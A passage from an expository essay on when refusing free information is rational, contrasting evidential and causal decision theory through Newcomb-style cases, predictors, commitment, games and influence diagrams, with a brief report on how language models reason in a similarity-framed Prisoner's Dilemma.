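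The better forecast therefore makes more patterns of behavior possible, and having more patterns to choose from can't hurt an agent that will stick to the one it picks. Ye argues that this reasoning works for most alternatives to expected utility theory, and for evidence that doesn't come from a partition.

Ye uses a version of the clock with four positions and the same bets. Suppose the agent has a 0.8 probability of correctly identifying what it has learned. If it looks and then follows its credences, it will usually buy the losing bet, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40 cents. Looking is valuable, however, if the agent has bound itself to make the opposite bet each time, because it can then expect to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20 cents.

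Ye thinks Conditionality is too weak, partly because it doesn't cover evidence like this. Ye also objects that an agent can satisfy Conditionality by deciding at once, since its act then depends on the answer to a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads. This second objection seems unfair, because Conditionality applies to every question the agent can freely use, so using a trivial one doesn't excuse the agent from using an informative one.

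Ye sets aside cases in which the agent's acts and the state of the world depend on each other. Maher's result covers some of these cases for causal agents, but the table shows that we can't extend Ye's principle to evidential agents in the same way.

### When a policy is not equivalent to the act

Conditionality's proof treats "decline whatever the answer" as the same option as "decline", but a predictor can make them different. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem tries to leave the opaque box empty for anyone who will look, whether or not they have committed to taking one box, and succeeds 99% of the time. An evidential agent that looks and keeps that commitment expects only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. It would do better to look and take both boxes, expecting $11,000, and much better to refuse to look, expecting $990,000.

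Even the power to commit can be bad news. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adapts a case from Ahmed in which an opaque box holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take one box, and nothing otherwise. A second box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees the agent's choice perfectly, but not the coin toss. Before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor got the number of boxes right. A bet on "right" wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet on "wrong" wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

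An agent that makes these choices one at a time can take one box, become sure that the predictor foresaw this, and bet on "right", for a total of $125. If the agent instead has to settle both choices together, and may choose only a causally ratifiable plan, the $125 plan is ruled out. An agent that supposes it will follow that plan believes that the box is full, and so thinks that taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would bring $175. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong". The box then has a 50% chance of being full, and the plan is worth 0.5 × $125 + 0.5 × $25 = $75.

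So an agent with more control expects $50 less. Schwarz explains that the extra control helps the agent make the most of whatever is in the box. If the box is empty, the coin-tossing plan brings an average of $25, while taking one box and betting on "right" loses $75. But the extra control is also a sign that the box is more likely to be empty. Schwarz concludes that the agent shouldn't bind its later choice in this case, even if it can. He regards such cases as unusual. Nothing like this happens in the coin bet if the predictor responds only to whether the agent asks.

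### Keeping to the policy

A policy is useful only if the agent later carries it out. After a "no" in the coin bet, the causal agent's credence in heads will be 0.81, so the bet will look worth about 0.43, but the policy requires it to decline. The evidential agent may find the opaque box empty, and must then leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

One solution is to take the choice away from the later self. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many students who favor one box would take it even if both boxes were transparent, because they think committing to one box makes the million likely. Evidential decision theory doesn't support them once they can see the money. But if they can commit themselves before the predictor acts, Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that they should. The commitment he means turns the later self into an automaton that carries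 out the plan without deciding anything.

A causal agent should make this early commitment too, because the commitment helps cause the prediction. Likewise, if it could commit to asking for the test before the predictor placed the coin, it could expect 0.85, the same as an evidential agent. Once the coin is in place, a commitment can only help the causal agent make better use of the test, which is worth 0.3.

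Binding also protects an agent against its own mistakes. Neth's Ann avoided seeing a coin toss because she might overreact and make a large bet. If she could commit to the small bet that the second toss will match the first, seeing the first toss would be worth 1/3 however likely she was to misread it. Ye notes that an agent with a suitable commitment device doesn't need to be sure that it will update its beliefs rationally.

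An agent without such a device would have to be resolute and keep to the policy by choice. Ye lists David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen among those who think a rational agent would do this, since it seems inconsistent to judge a policy best and then abandon it when the event it covers occurs. Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld defend sophisticated choice instead. Buchak suggests the dispute may depend on whether we think of an agent as a single person extended over time or as a series of temporary selves with separate interests. Ye avoids taking sides by limiting the principle to agents that are certain they will be resolute.

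The choice between these views also matters for agents whose credences are ranges, for whom Good's theorem can fail. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, identifies the treatment of sequential choices as a key factor in that failure. Bradley and Steele prefer rules that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require the agent to avoid it.

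Causal decision theorists can hardly avoid the question of resoluteness, because the theory's verdict on a plan can change even when the agent learns only what it has just done. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, discusses a case of Gallow's in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has taken box A. If it expects to keep A, it thinks B holds $100. If it expects to swap, it thinks A holds the bill and B is empty. Swapping looks $40 better either way, so the causal agent pays $60 for an empty box.

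The agent could have had an empty box for free by keeping its first one. Schwarz finds that if the agent considers whole plans at the start, its only stable state is indecision between the three plans in which it takes a box and keeps it. After the first step, each of these plans looks wrong to the agent.

In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) traces a related problem, raised by Jack Spencer, to a discrepancy between how causal decision theorists usually value present acts and how they value future ones. Rothfus proposes a version of the theory based on plans, which removes the discrepancy. The causal agent in the coin bet shows a similar discrepancy, because it evaluates asking as something it can decide but treats its later bet as a fact to predict. Evaluating the two together would raise the value of the test from −0.5 to 0.3, but the agent would still need a reason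 to decline after hearing a "no".

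## Do agents who refuse information do better or worse?

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". The ostrich of legend buries its head in the sand to avoid seeing a danger, which doesn't remove the danger. An evidential agent that pays not to look in Newcomb's opaque box seems to make the same mistake, since refusing to look won't put money in the box.

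Evidentialists can reply that agents who refuse the information end up richer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who refuse to look and take one box average $990,000, while agents who look average $11,000. This is a version of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which Weatherson (2024) quotes from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. According to this argument, causal decision theory commits its followers to an option that does worse, since everyone can see in advance that one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers.

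The two sides can also disagree about whether looking is free. For a causalist, it is free because it doesn't change the contents of the box, the options or the payoffs. An evidentialist can agree that the experimenter charges nothing, but will judge looking by how much people who look end up with. By that standard, looking comes with a heavy loss, even though it doesn't cause the loss. Counting this loss as a cost would preserve Good's theorem only by making it trivial.

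The comparison with the ostrich is unfair in one respect, because an agent following evidential decision theory doesn't avoid news merely because it might be bad. If the agent had no choice left to make, and its decision to look were no evidence of what the box contained, the possible good and bad news would balance out and the agent would be indifferent to looking.

### Equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), argues that we can judge how well people choose by their wealth only if they had the same opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people always take one box and the others always take both, the blue-eyed people will be much richer. But they know their own eye color, and each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells thinks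 that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are also rich because they had better opportunities.

Wells accepts that evidential agents also end up richer than causal agents when they can pay not to look. Someone who looked and then took only the opaque box, whatever it contained, would be richer still, because they would usually find the million and wouldn't pay the fee. That behavior is irrational under both theories, so Wells doesn't treat average winnings in this case as evidence for anything.

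Arntzenius had offered a fairer test, using the bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox. After hearing whether their bet will win, evidential bettors back the Red Sox and lose money on average, while Arntzenius argued that causal bettors back the Yankees and make money. Wells finds a mistake in this argument. A causal bettor who hears "you will lose" prefers the Yankees only if their credence in a Yankees win is above 2/3. But if they are sure that they will back the Yankees and lose, they must be sure that the Yankees will lose. So they can't foresee always backing the Yankees, and they too would pay a small fee not to hear the prediction.

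Wells's own case avoids this difficulty. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but it can either take it for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying is pointless, since the agent gets the same box either way. A predictor then foresees whether the agent will buy the box, and sets a light accordingly:

| | Predicted to take the box for free | Predicted to buy it |
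|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, the average returns from each choice, before any fee, are:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
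| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |

An evidential agent that looks will buy the box whatever it sees. If the light is on, buying is a sure sign of the check, because the predictor always turns the light off for a buyer whose box contains the bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign of the bill. The agent foresees that it would buy the box after looking and lose $2,000 on average, so it pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that both agents still behave this way if the predictor is 99% accurate.

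Buying is better in both columns but worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. The light is on for 3/4 of the agents that take the box for free, but for only 1/4 of those that buy it. An agent's choice is evidence about the light but not about what is in the box. Looking therefore fails Schwarz's answer condition, as the peek in Newcomb's problem does, and the evidential agent would pay up to $3,000 to avoid looking.

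Wells argues that causal agents must do better because they make better decisions, since a fair coin determines what is in every agent's box. An evidential agent would do just as well if it could commit itself to taking the box for free, but Wells replies that causal agents can't commit themselves either, so this inability can't explain why evidential agents do worse.

### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which evidential agents have the same opportunities as causal agents but end up poorer. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He also offers a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but end up worse off.

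Weatherson reports that Ahmed also thinks the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence when they decide whether to look. Each agent knows it will use its own decision theory afterwards, so they expect looking to lead to different choices. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two agents don't face the same decision problem.

Ahmed is right that the two theories agree about the first decision if the agents expect to make the same later choice. A causal agent that expected to buy the box after looking would also pay $2,000 to avoid looking, and an evidential agent that expected to take the box for free would look. But the evidential agent's problem begins with the later choice, when it follows its theory and pays $3,000 for a box it could take for free. An evidentialist can defend this choice by pointing out that, among agents that see the same light, those that buy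 the box do better on average.

Weatherson answers that agents in Newcomb's problem have different beliefs too. The causal agent expects to take both boxes, so it thinks the opaque box is empty, while the evidential agent thinks it is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't argue for one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. This seems right, so even if Ahmed's complaint about the evidence defeats Wells's case, it also weakens the main argument for one-boxing.

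### Weatherson's coin and signal

Weatherson's own case is a game against a demon. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent but not to the demon. The agent says "up" or "down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "down" | 0 | 0 |
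| Tails, agent says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, agent says "down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly how the coin landed. Before the game, he predicts almost perfectly what the agent would say after heads and after tails. If he predicted that the agent would say the same thing either way, he can't learn anything about the coin from what it says, so he tosses his own coin to choose his guess. He does the same if the agent says something he didn't predict.

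After heads, the agent should clearly say "up", which pays at least 40, while "down" pays nothing. After tails, its average payoff depends on what the demon predicted it would say:

| After tails | Demon predicted "up" | Demon predicted "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "down" | 22 | 44 |

In the first column, the demon tosses his coin, so 34 is the average of 40 and 28, and 22 is the average of 0 and 44. In the second column, he takes "up" to mean heads and "down" to mean tails.

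An evidential agent treats its choice as a sign of the prediction, so it compares 34 for "up" with 44 for "down" and says "down". The demon can then always work out how the coin landed. The agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

In Gallow's causal theory, the improvement news is 34 − 22 = 12 for "up" and 44 − 40 = 4 for "down", so the agent says "up". The agent also says "up" after heads, so the demon has to toss his coin. The four payoffs for "up" are then equally likely, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

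Other causal theories have different implications here. By the ordinary formula for U, an agent should say "up" after tails only if its credence that the demon predicted "up" is above 1/4. Weatherson notes that the versions that Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson defend agree with evidential decision theory in this case, so agents who follow them would also average 42.

Weatherson argues that Ahmed's complaint about different evidence doesn't apply, because all the agents would say "up" after heads and know that the demon foresaw this. He goes too far in saying that they have the same beliefs after tails. An agent that knows which theory it follows can infer what the demon predicted, so followers of evidential decision theory and followers of Gallow's theory will infer different predictions. But evidential decision theory recommends "down" and Gallow's theory recommends "up" whatever the agent's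 credence about the prediction, so this difference in beliefs doesn't explain the disagreement.

Weatherson's agents have to see the coin. Suppose instead that the agent can decline to look, and that the demon doesn't see whether it looks but has predicted both whether it will look and what it will say. An agent that hasn't seen the coin must say the same thing either way, so the demon tosses his own coin. Saying "up" is then worth 127. Saying "down" is worth 0 after heads and 22 after tails, or 11 on average. The evidential agent would say "up" and average 127, the same as Gallow's agent. Seeing the coin would reduce its average to 42, so it should decline, and it would accept a loss of up to 85 to avoid seeing it. Gallow's agent always says "up", so it is indifferent to looking.

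This loss of 85 has two parts. If the demon expects the agent to say "down" after tails, an agent that always says "up" gets 40 every time, 87 less than 127. Switching to "down" after tails then raises its average by 2. So looking is bad for the evidential agent almost entirely because of what it indicates about the demon's prediction. A causalist will say that the look is free because it doesn't change that prediction, but evidential agents that refuse it still do three times as well as those that accept.

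### Paying for a less reliable warning

Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about the ostrich but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. One reason is that functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing. It asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave one answer or another, wherever someone runs or simulates it. If the predictor's choice depends on that procedure, the theory can favor one box without treating the choice as good news. Another is that an agent that pays not to look in the box is trying to prevent a later choice that it now thinks is bad. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore describe a case in which no later choice depends on the information.

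Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free their prisoner, John, if it landed heads, and torture him if it landed tails. Before doing either, they flash a light twice. Each flash is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first flash, and he is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. One flash is bright and the other is dim, in random order, so John never has the same experience twice. This avoids a dispute about how he should update his beliefs when an experience might be repeated.

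Suppose John sees a dim red flash. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of this was 0.9 given tails and 0.1 given heads, so his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, we have to consider when the dim flash came:

| | Chance of dim red given tails | Chance of dim red given heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dim flash comes first | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dim flash comes second | 0.99 | 0.19 |
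| Average | 0.945 | 0.145 |

A second flash is more likely to be red because John may have paid for a red one after the first. His credence in torture is therefore 0.945/(0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867. Under evidential decision theory, John should pay if he cares enough about torture for this difference to be worth a dollar or two.

Paying doesn't protect John, because the kidnappers torture half of the prisoners who pay and half of those who don't. It only produces more false alarms, which make each red flash less worrying. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends some false warnings. Each warning would then be less worrying, but the customer would have just as many migraines. An evidential agent wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, but on receiving a warning it would be glad to learn that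 it had already bought them. John is in a similar position, because his paying after a red flash is evidence that he also paid after an earlier one.

Causal and functional decision theory both recommend that John not pay. Evidential decision theory would recommend the same before the first flash, because his credence in tails is then 0.5 whether or not he is someone who will pay. As in the previous cases, the agent later does something it would have rejected earlier.

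This is a better case for Lewis's charge than the peek, because John pays to make his information worse and gets nothing for it. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument also counts against the evidential agent here, since agents who pay end up poorer and no safer than those who don't. The case doesn't need a predictor, but John must be sure that he acts the same way on both occasions. For readers who think that forgetting is irrational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest using twins who are sure that they will make the same choice. They concede that requiring ratifiable choices might change the verdict, but they are skeptical of that requirement.

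In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells makes a related charge against evidential decision theory, using the example of a student who wants to pass a test and should therefore study. He argues that nothing the student does should make slacking off rational, but that evidential decision theory lets the student do this and sometimes even advises it.

### Causal agents that pay to lose

Causal agents can lose money in similarly odd ways. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

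At least one box must contain $3, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both. The buyer's credences that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so the buyer must give at least one box a 50% or higher chance of being full. A causal buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. But whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of being full, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents, which an evidential agent avoids by buying nothing.

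In a second version, the seller makes the offer on Tuesday, but on Monday the buyer can pay 20 cents to avoid it. A causal buyer knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so they pay the 20 cents, although they could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. This buyer resembles Wells's evidential agent, which pays $2,000 to stop itself from spending $3,000.

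Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is more serious than earning less than a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem never pays more than it expects to get back, but here it voluntarily accepts a loss, and other people have an incentive to make it the offer. They also argue that an evidential agent can explain why it changes its mind after looking in a box, since it has learned what is inside, whereas the causal agent learns nothing comparable between Monday and Tuesday.

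Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a causalist buyer couldn't rely on tossing a coin to become unpredictable, because a seller who can see the buyer doing this could leave both boxes empty. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because neither buying nor declining is ratifiable. If the buyer declines, for example, both boxes are probably full, so buying would look better. A causal agent that chose its whole policy on Monday would save the 20 cents, but it would still lose money if the seller made only the Tuesday offer.

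*Frustration and Delay* describes a causal agent that turns down free money. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box it will end up with, and the money is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 makes no difference to which box the agent takes or where the million is. If the scan is 99% accurate, a causal agent values accepting at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, because it expects to pick the empty box later. But it values taking at least one of the boxes now at $500,000 or more. It therefore refuses the $1,000, and would refuse it whenever the scan was more than 50.1% accurate.

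These cases make it hard to argue that evidential decision theory is irrational simply because its followers pay to avoid their own later choices. They don't show that Good's theorem fails for the causal agents, since none of those agents refuses evidence.

### What average winnings can prove

Schwarz argues that comparing average winnings is informative only if the agents face the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Ahmed groups agents by what they know when they choose. Schwarz groups them by the facts outside their control, including what is in the boxes. Within each of Schwarz's groups, agents that look and take both boxes win $1,000 more than agents that refuse to look and take only the opaque one, although the refusers win much more on average across all the groups.

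Schwarz admits that he can't justify his way of grouping agents without assuming something an evidentialist would reject, and he thinks Ahmed is in the same position. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. This holds for disputes between the two theories, but when there is no predictor, we can see that paying $3,000 for a free box is foolish without settling how to group agents.

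Ahmed has also challenged the claim that two-boxers who leave with $1,000 had no opportunity to make more. He compares them to people in Harry Frankfurt's examples, in which someone stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never needs to. Defenders of these examples typically say that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also use the lack of opportunity to excuse the two-boxers.

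Even if we could agree on how to compare agents, the result might depend on payoffs that have nothing to do with the disputed choice. Weatherson replaces the 400 in his game with a variable, x. Gallow's agent then averages (108 + x)/4, while the evidential agent still averages 42:

| x | Evidential agent | Gallow's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 32 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 400 | 42 | 127 |

The agent can get x only if the coin lands heads, and both theories recommend "up" after heads for any positive x. They disagree only about what to say after tails, when x is no longer available. Yet the size of x determines which theory's followers win more on average. Weatherson concludes that average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Evidential decision theory evaluates each choice by what may still happen, so its defenders can't consistently argue from average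 winnings.

An evidential agent deciding whether to see the coin will decline if x is above 60 and agree if x is below 60. It will then average at least as much as Gallow's agent for every positive x, so in this game evidential agents do worse only when they can't refuse the information.

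## What this means for agents that gather information

An agent that is free to refuse information needs a way to tell when refusing makes sense. "Always look when it is free" is a good rule in most situations. Before adopting it, or building it into an agent, we can check for exceptions with five questions:

1. Does looking change the state, or what any final act is worth in a given state?
2. Is the decision to look evidence about the state?
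3. Will the final act be evidence about the state, or about what the look would show?
4. Will whoever makes the final choice share the agent's present goals and update well on what they see?
5. Can the agent fix in advance what it will do after each answer?

Looking is safe if the answer is "no" to questions 1, 2 and 3 and "yes" to question 4. Any other answer is a reason to calculate the value of looking, which may still be positive. For example, if a predictor is 60% accurate, asking for the coin test is evidence about the coin, but causal and evidential agents should both still ask. Question 5 is about a remedy, because a policy sometimes removes a problem identified by the other questions.

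Suppose a delivery company is choosing a route for a van. The motorway takes 30 minutes if it is clear and 90 if there is a jam, and the back road always takes 50. The company's credence in a jam is 0.3, so the motorway takes 48 minutes on average and is the better choice. The company can also read a free traffic bulletin, which is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a jam. The bulletin will announce a jam with probability 0.34, in which case the van should take the back road. Otherwise the van should take the motorway, which will average about 32.7 minutes. With the bulletin, the expected journey is 0.34 × 50 + 0.66 × 32.7 = 38.6 minutes, a saving of 9.4 minutes.

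Every answer is harmless here. Reading the bulletin doesn't affect the traffic, and nobody arranged the traffic based on a guess about whether the company would read the bulletin or which road the van would take. The reader wants the van to arrive quickly and can do the arithmetic.

If only the answer to question 4 changes, the driver makes the final choice and earns more the longer the journey takes. Without the bulletin, the driver takes the back road, which is slower on average. With it, the driver takes the motorway after an announcement of a jam and the back road otherwise, for an average of 0.34 × 77.6 + 0.66 × 50 = 59.4 minutes. Letting the driver see the bulletin therefore lengthens the average journey by 9.4 minutes. If the company can tell the driver in advance which road to take after each announcement, and enforce the instruction, the average falls to 38.6 minutes again.

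The later chooser may also be the agent itself, with different goals. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an agent is part of its environment, which might modify the agent's algorithm, causing it to depart from its plan.

### Agents that others can predict

Everitt, Leike and Hutter argue that situations like those in Questions 2 and 3 are fairly common outside thought experiments, as when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy or parents predict what their children intend to do. An AI system may be especially easy to predict, because the predictor may have its source code.

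*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives figures from an experiment on Newcomb's problem by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. No program actually predicted the participants' choices, but Shafir and Tversky reported afterwards that a simple rule based on answers to earlier questions would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. If a predictor were equally accurate about people who looked in the opaque box, an evidential agent would assign a value of $700,000 to refusing to look and $291,000 to looking.

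The paper also argues that a case stops being a Newcomb problem if the participants know enough to work out the prediction. Suppose the predictor uses only each participant's category, such as an age group. Participants who know their category and how the predictor uses it can work out the prediction, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it. The case is still a Newcomb problem if they don't know their category, which is plausible if it depends on something like a gene variant. A designer can therefore sometimes make the answer to question 3 "no" by letting the agent see whatever the predictor saw.

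We also need to know whether the agent treats its own choices as evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

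Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly about maximizing their own payoff, and it more often included the argument that similar players will choose alike as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player.

These models seem to differ much as evidential and causal agents do, although the evidence is only suggestive. Two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. A careful evidential agent would ignore those scores if it knew where they came from.

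Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of 407 questions about agents that face predictions of their own behavior or interact with near copies. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. But a model that can work out what each theory recommends might still follow either one.

### When others know that an agent has looked

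Looking can change what an agent's acts are worth by changing what other people do. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, discusses a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, which we can tell as a story about an investor and a manager. The investor either keeps some money safe, for a gain of 1, or invests it with the manager. Investing gains 2 if the manager runs a shared project and nothing if the manager runs a private one. There are two private projects, and a fair coin has settled which of them will succeed. With one choice of numbers, the manager's payoffs are:

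| Manager's project | Investor invests | Investor keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 0.50 |
| Private, succeeds | 3 | 0.75 |
| Private, fails | 0 | 0 |

A manager who doesn't know which private project will succeed can expect only 1.5 from picking one if the investor invests, and 0.375 if not. The shared project is better in both cases. The investor can work this out and invests, so the manager gets 2.

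Suppose the manager can find out for free which private project will succeed, and the investor will know whether the manager has done so. An informed manager will always run the successful private project, so the investor keeps the money and the manager gets 0.75. The manager should refuse the information and would pay up to 1.25 to avoid it.

The information itself is useful. A manager who learned it secretly would still receive the investment and would get 3, a gain of 1. The investor's response reduces the manager's payoff by 2.25. Osborne argues that information can't hurt a lone decision-maker because "she can ignore the information". Ignoring it helps the manager only if the investor can be sure that the manager will do so. A manager who could publicly commit to the shared project before looking would get 2 and lose nothing.

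This game is not a counterexample to Skyrms's theorem for causal agents. A state can't include whether the investor invests, because looking influences that. The state must instead describe how the investor would respond, such as "would invest if the manager didn't look, and would keep the money if the manager did". In that state, the shared project is worth 2 if the manager hasn't looked and 0.5 if the manager has, so the theorem's premise about payoffs fails. A causal manager refuses to look because looking would cause a loss, and an evidential manager refuses too.

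The two theories disagree if the investor has already decided by predicting whether the manager would look. Looking then has no effect on the investment. For a causal manager, looking raises the payoff from 2 to 3 if the investor has invested and from 0.5 to 0.75 if not, so the manager looks. For an evidential manager, looking is a sign that there is no investment. If the prediction is right with probability r, the evidential manager compares:

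V(L) = 0.75r + 3(1 − r)

V(N) = 2r + 0.5(1 − r)

The evidential manager refuses if r is above 2/3. So in a game, looking at information causes a loss if other players respond to the look itself, but is only bad news if they respond to a forecast of it.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to showing that information hurts in games by comparing the equilibria of two different games, as is usually done. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game and proves that if only one player gets better information, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. In our example, suppose the investor can't tell whether the manager is informed and has credence q that the manager is. Investing is worth 2(1 − q), so the investor invests if q is below 0.5. An informed manager then gets 3 and an uninformed one gets 2. If q is above 0.5, an informed manager gets 0.75 and an uninformed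 one gets 0.5. The informed manager does better in both cases, but both managers get less when the investor thinks the manager is probably informed.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. Buyers know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones, so they fear paying a good car's price for a bad one and may not buy at all. Dealers can reassure them with certificates and warranties. Wheeler notes that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also restore the market.

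How often information hurts depends on what we allow it to change. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples in which information helps every player, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or hurts both. Only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, escape such results, and only under certain conditions. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove that in almost any game, some small change in information hurts a given player, unless we restrict which changes are possible.

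### Value of information in an influence diagram

Engineers often calculate the value of information with an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a chance event or payoff shows what it depends on, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram for the coin bet has arrows from the coin to the test result and from both the coin and the bet to the payoff.

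To value the test, we add an arrow from the test result to the bet and compare the best policy with and without it. Without the arrow, the best policy is to decline the bet, which is worth 0. With the arrow, the best policy is to bet only after a "yes", which is worth 0.3. An arrow from the coin itself would raise the value to 0.5.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how much we can learn from the graph alone when there is a single decision, D. Let X be a node that D doesn't influence. We add an arrow from X to D, hold fixed D and everything the agent observes other than X, and check whether any open path still joins X to a payoff that D influences. Holding a node fixed closes every path through it, except those on which both neighboring arrows point into the node. Such a path is closed at that node unless we hold fixed the node or something it influences.

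If no path is open, X is worthless to the agent in every model with that graph, but an open path means that X has positive value in at least one such model. In the coin bet, an open path runs from the test result back to the coin and on to the payoff. If the agent can already see the coin, that path is closed and the test is worthless.

The graph can't show whether a test with an open path is valuable for a particular agent. The weaker coin test has the same graph as the original test but is worth 0.

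As in Ahmed and Salow's argument for Conditionality, an agent with an extra arrow can still use any policy it had before, so the value of information can never be negative in these diagrams. The guarantee depends on several features of the model, each of which excludes some of the cases in which agents refuse to look:

| Feature of the model | Cases it excludes |
|---|---|
| Adding the arrow changes nothing else, including the probabilities of the states | Fuel gauge, spoiled novel, manager and investor, coin bet with a predictor, Rain |
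| Anything that the decision doesn't influence is equally likely under every policy | Peek in Newcomb's problem, Middle Knowledge |
| The agent learns the exact value of a node | Unmarked clock, handkerchief |
| The agent carries out the best policy | Driver who prefers slow routes, Ann's possible overreaction |

An arrow with positive value therefore shows that the information would be useful to an agent that could have it without side effects and act on it as planned. We still need the five questions to find out whether the agent meets both conditions.

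We can include some of the excluded cases by modeling looking as a separate decision, with arrows to whatever it affects. In the manager's game, the diagram would then have more than one decision, and an arrow from the look to the investor's choice. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the graphical test to diagrams with several decisions, provided that we can optimize the decisions one at a time in a suitable order. The method repeatedly removes arrows that can't carry useful information, because removing one arrow may make another useless.

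The extended criterion doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decision. This memory can look useful in the graph but be worth nothing, because an agent that chooses its earlier decision as part of a policy already knows what it did.

### Planning over several observations

Many agents make a series of observations and choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider an agent that repeatedly acts and then observes something, in an environment with a hidden state that may influence both. The agent plans backwards from the last step and considers only plans it would actually follow. It values each act by the observations that might come next, and the theories disagree about how to assign probabilities to them:

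- An action-evidential agent uses probabilities conditional on what has happened so far and the next act.
- A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do afterwards.
- A causal agent treats the next act as an intervention that gives no evidence about the hidden state.

All three treat their past acts as evidence. In Newcomb's problem with a free look in the opaque box, a 99% accurate predictor and an initial credence of 0.5 that the box is full, the main plans are worth:

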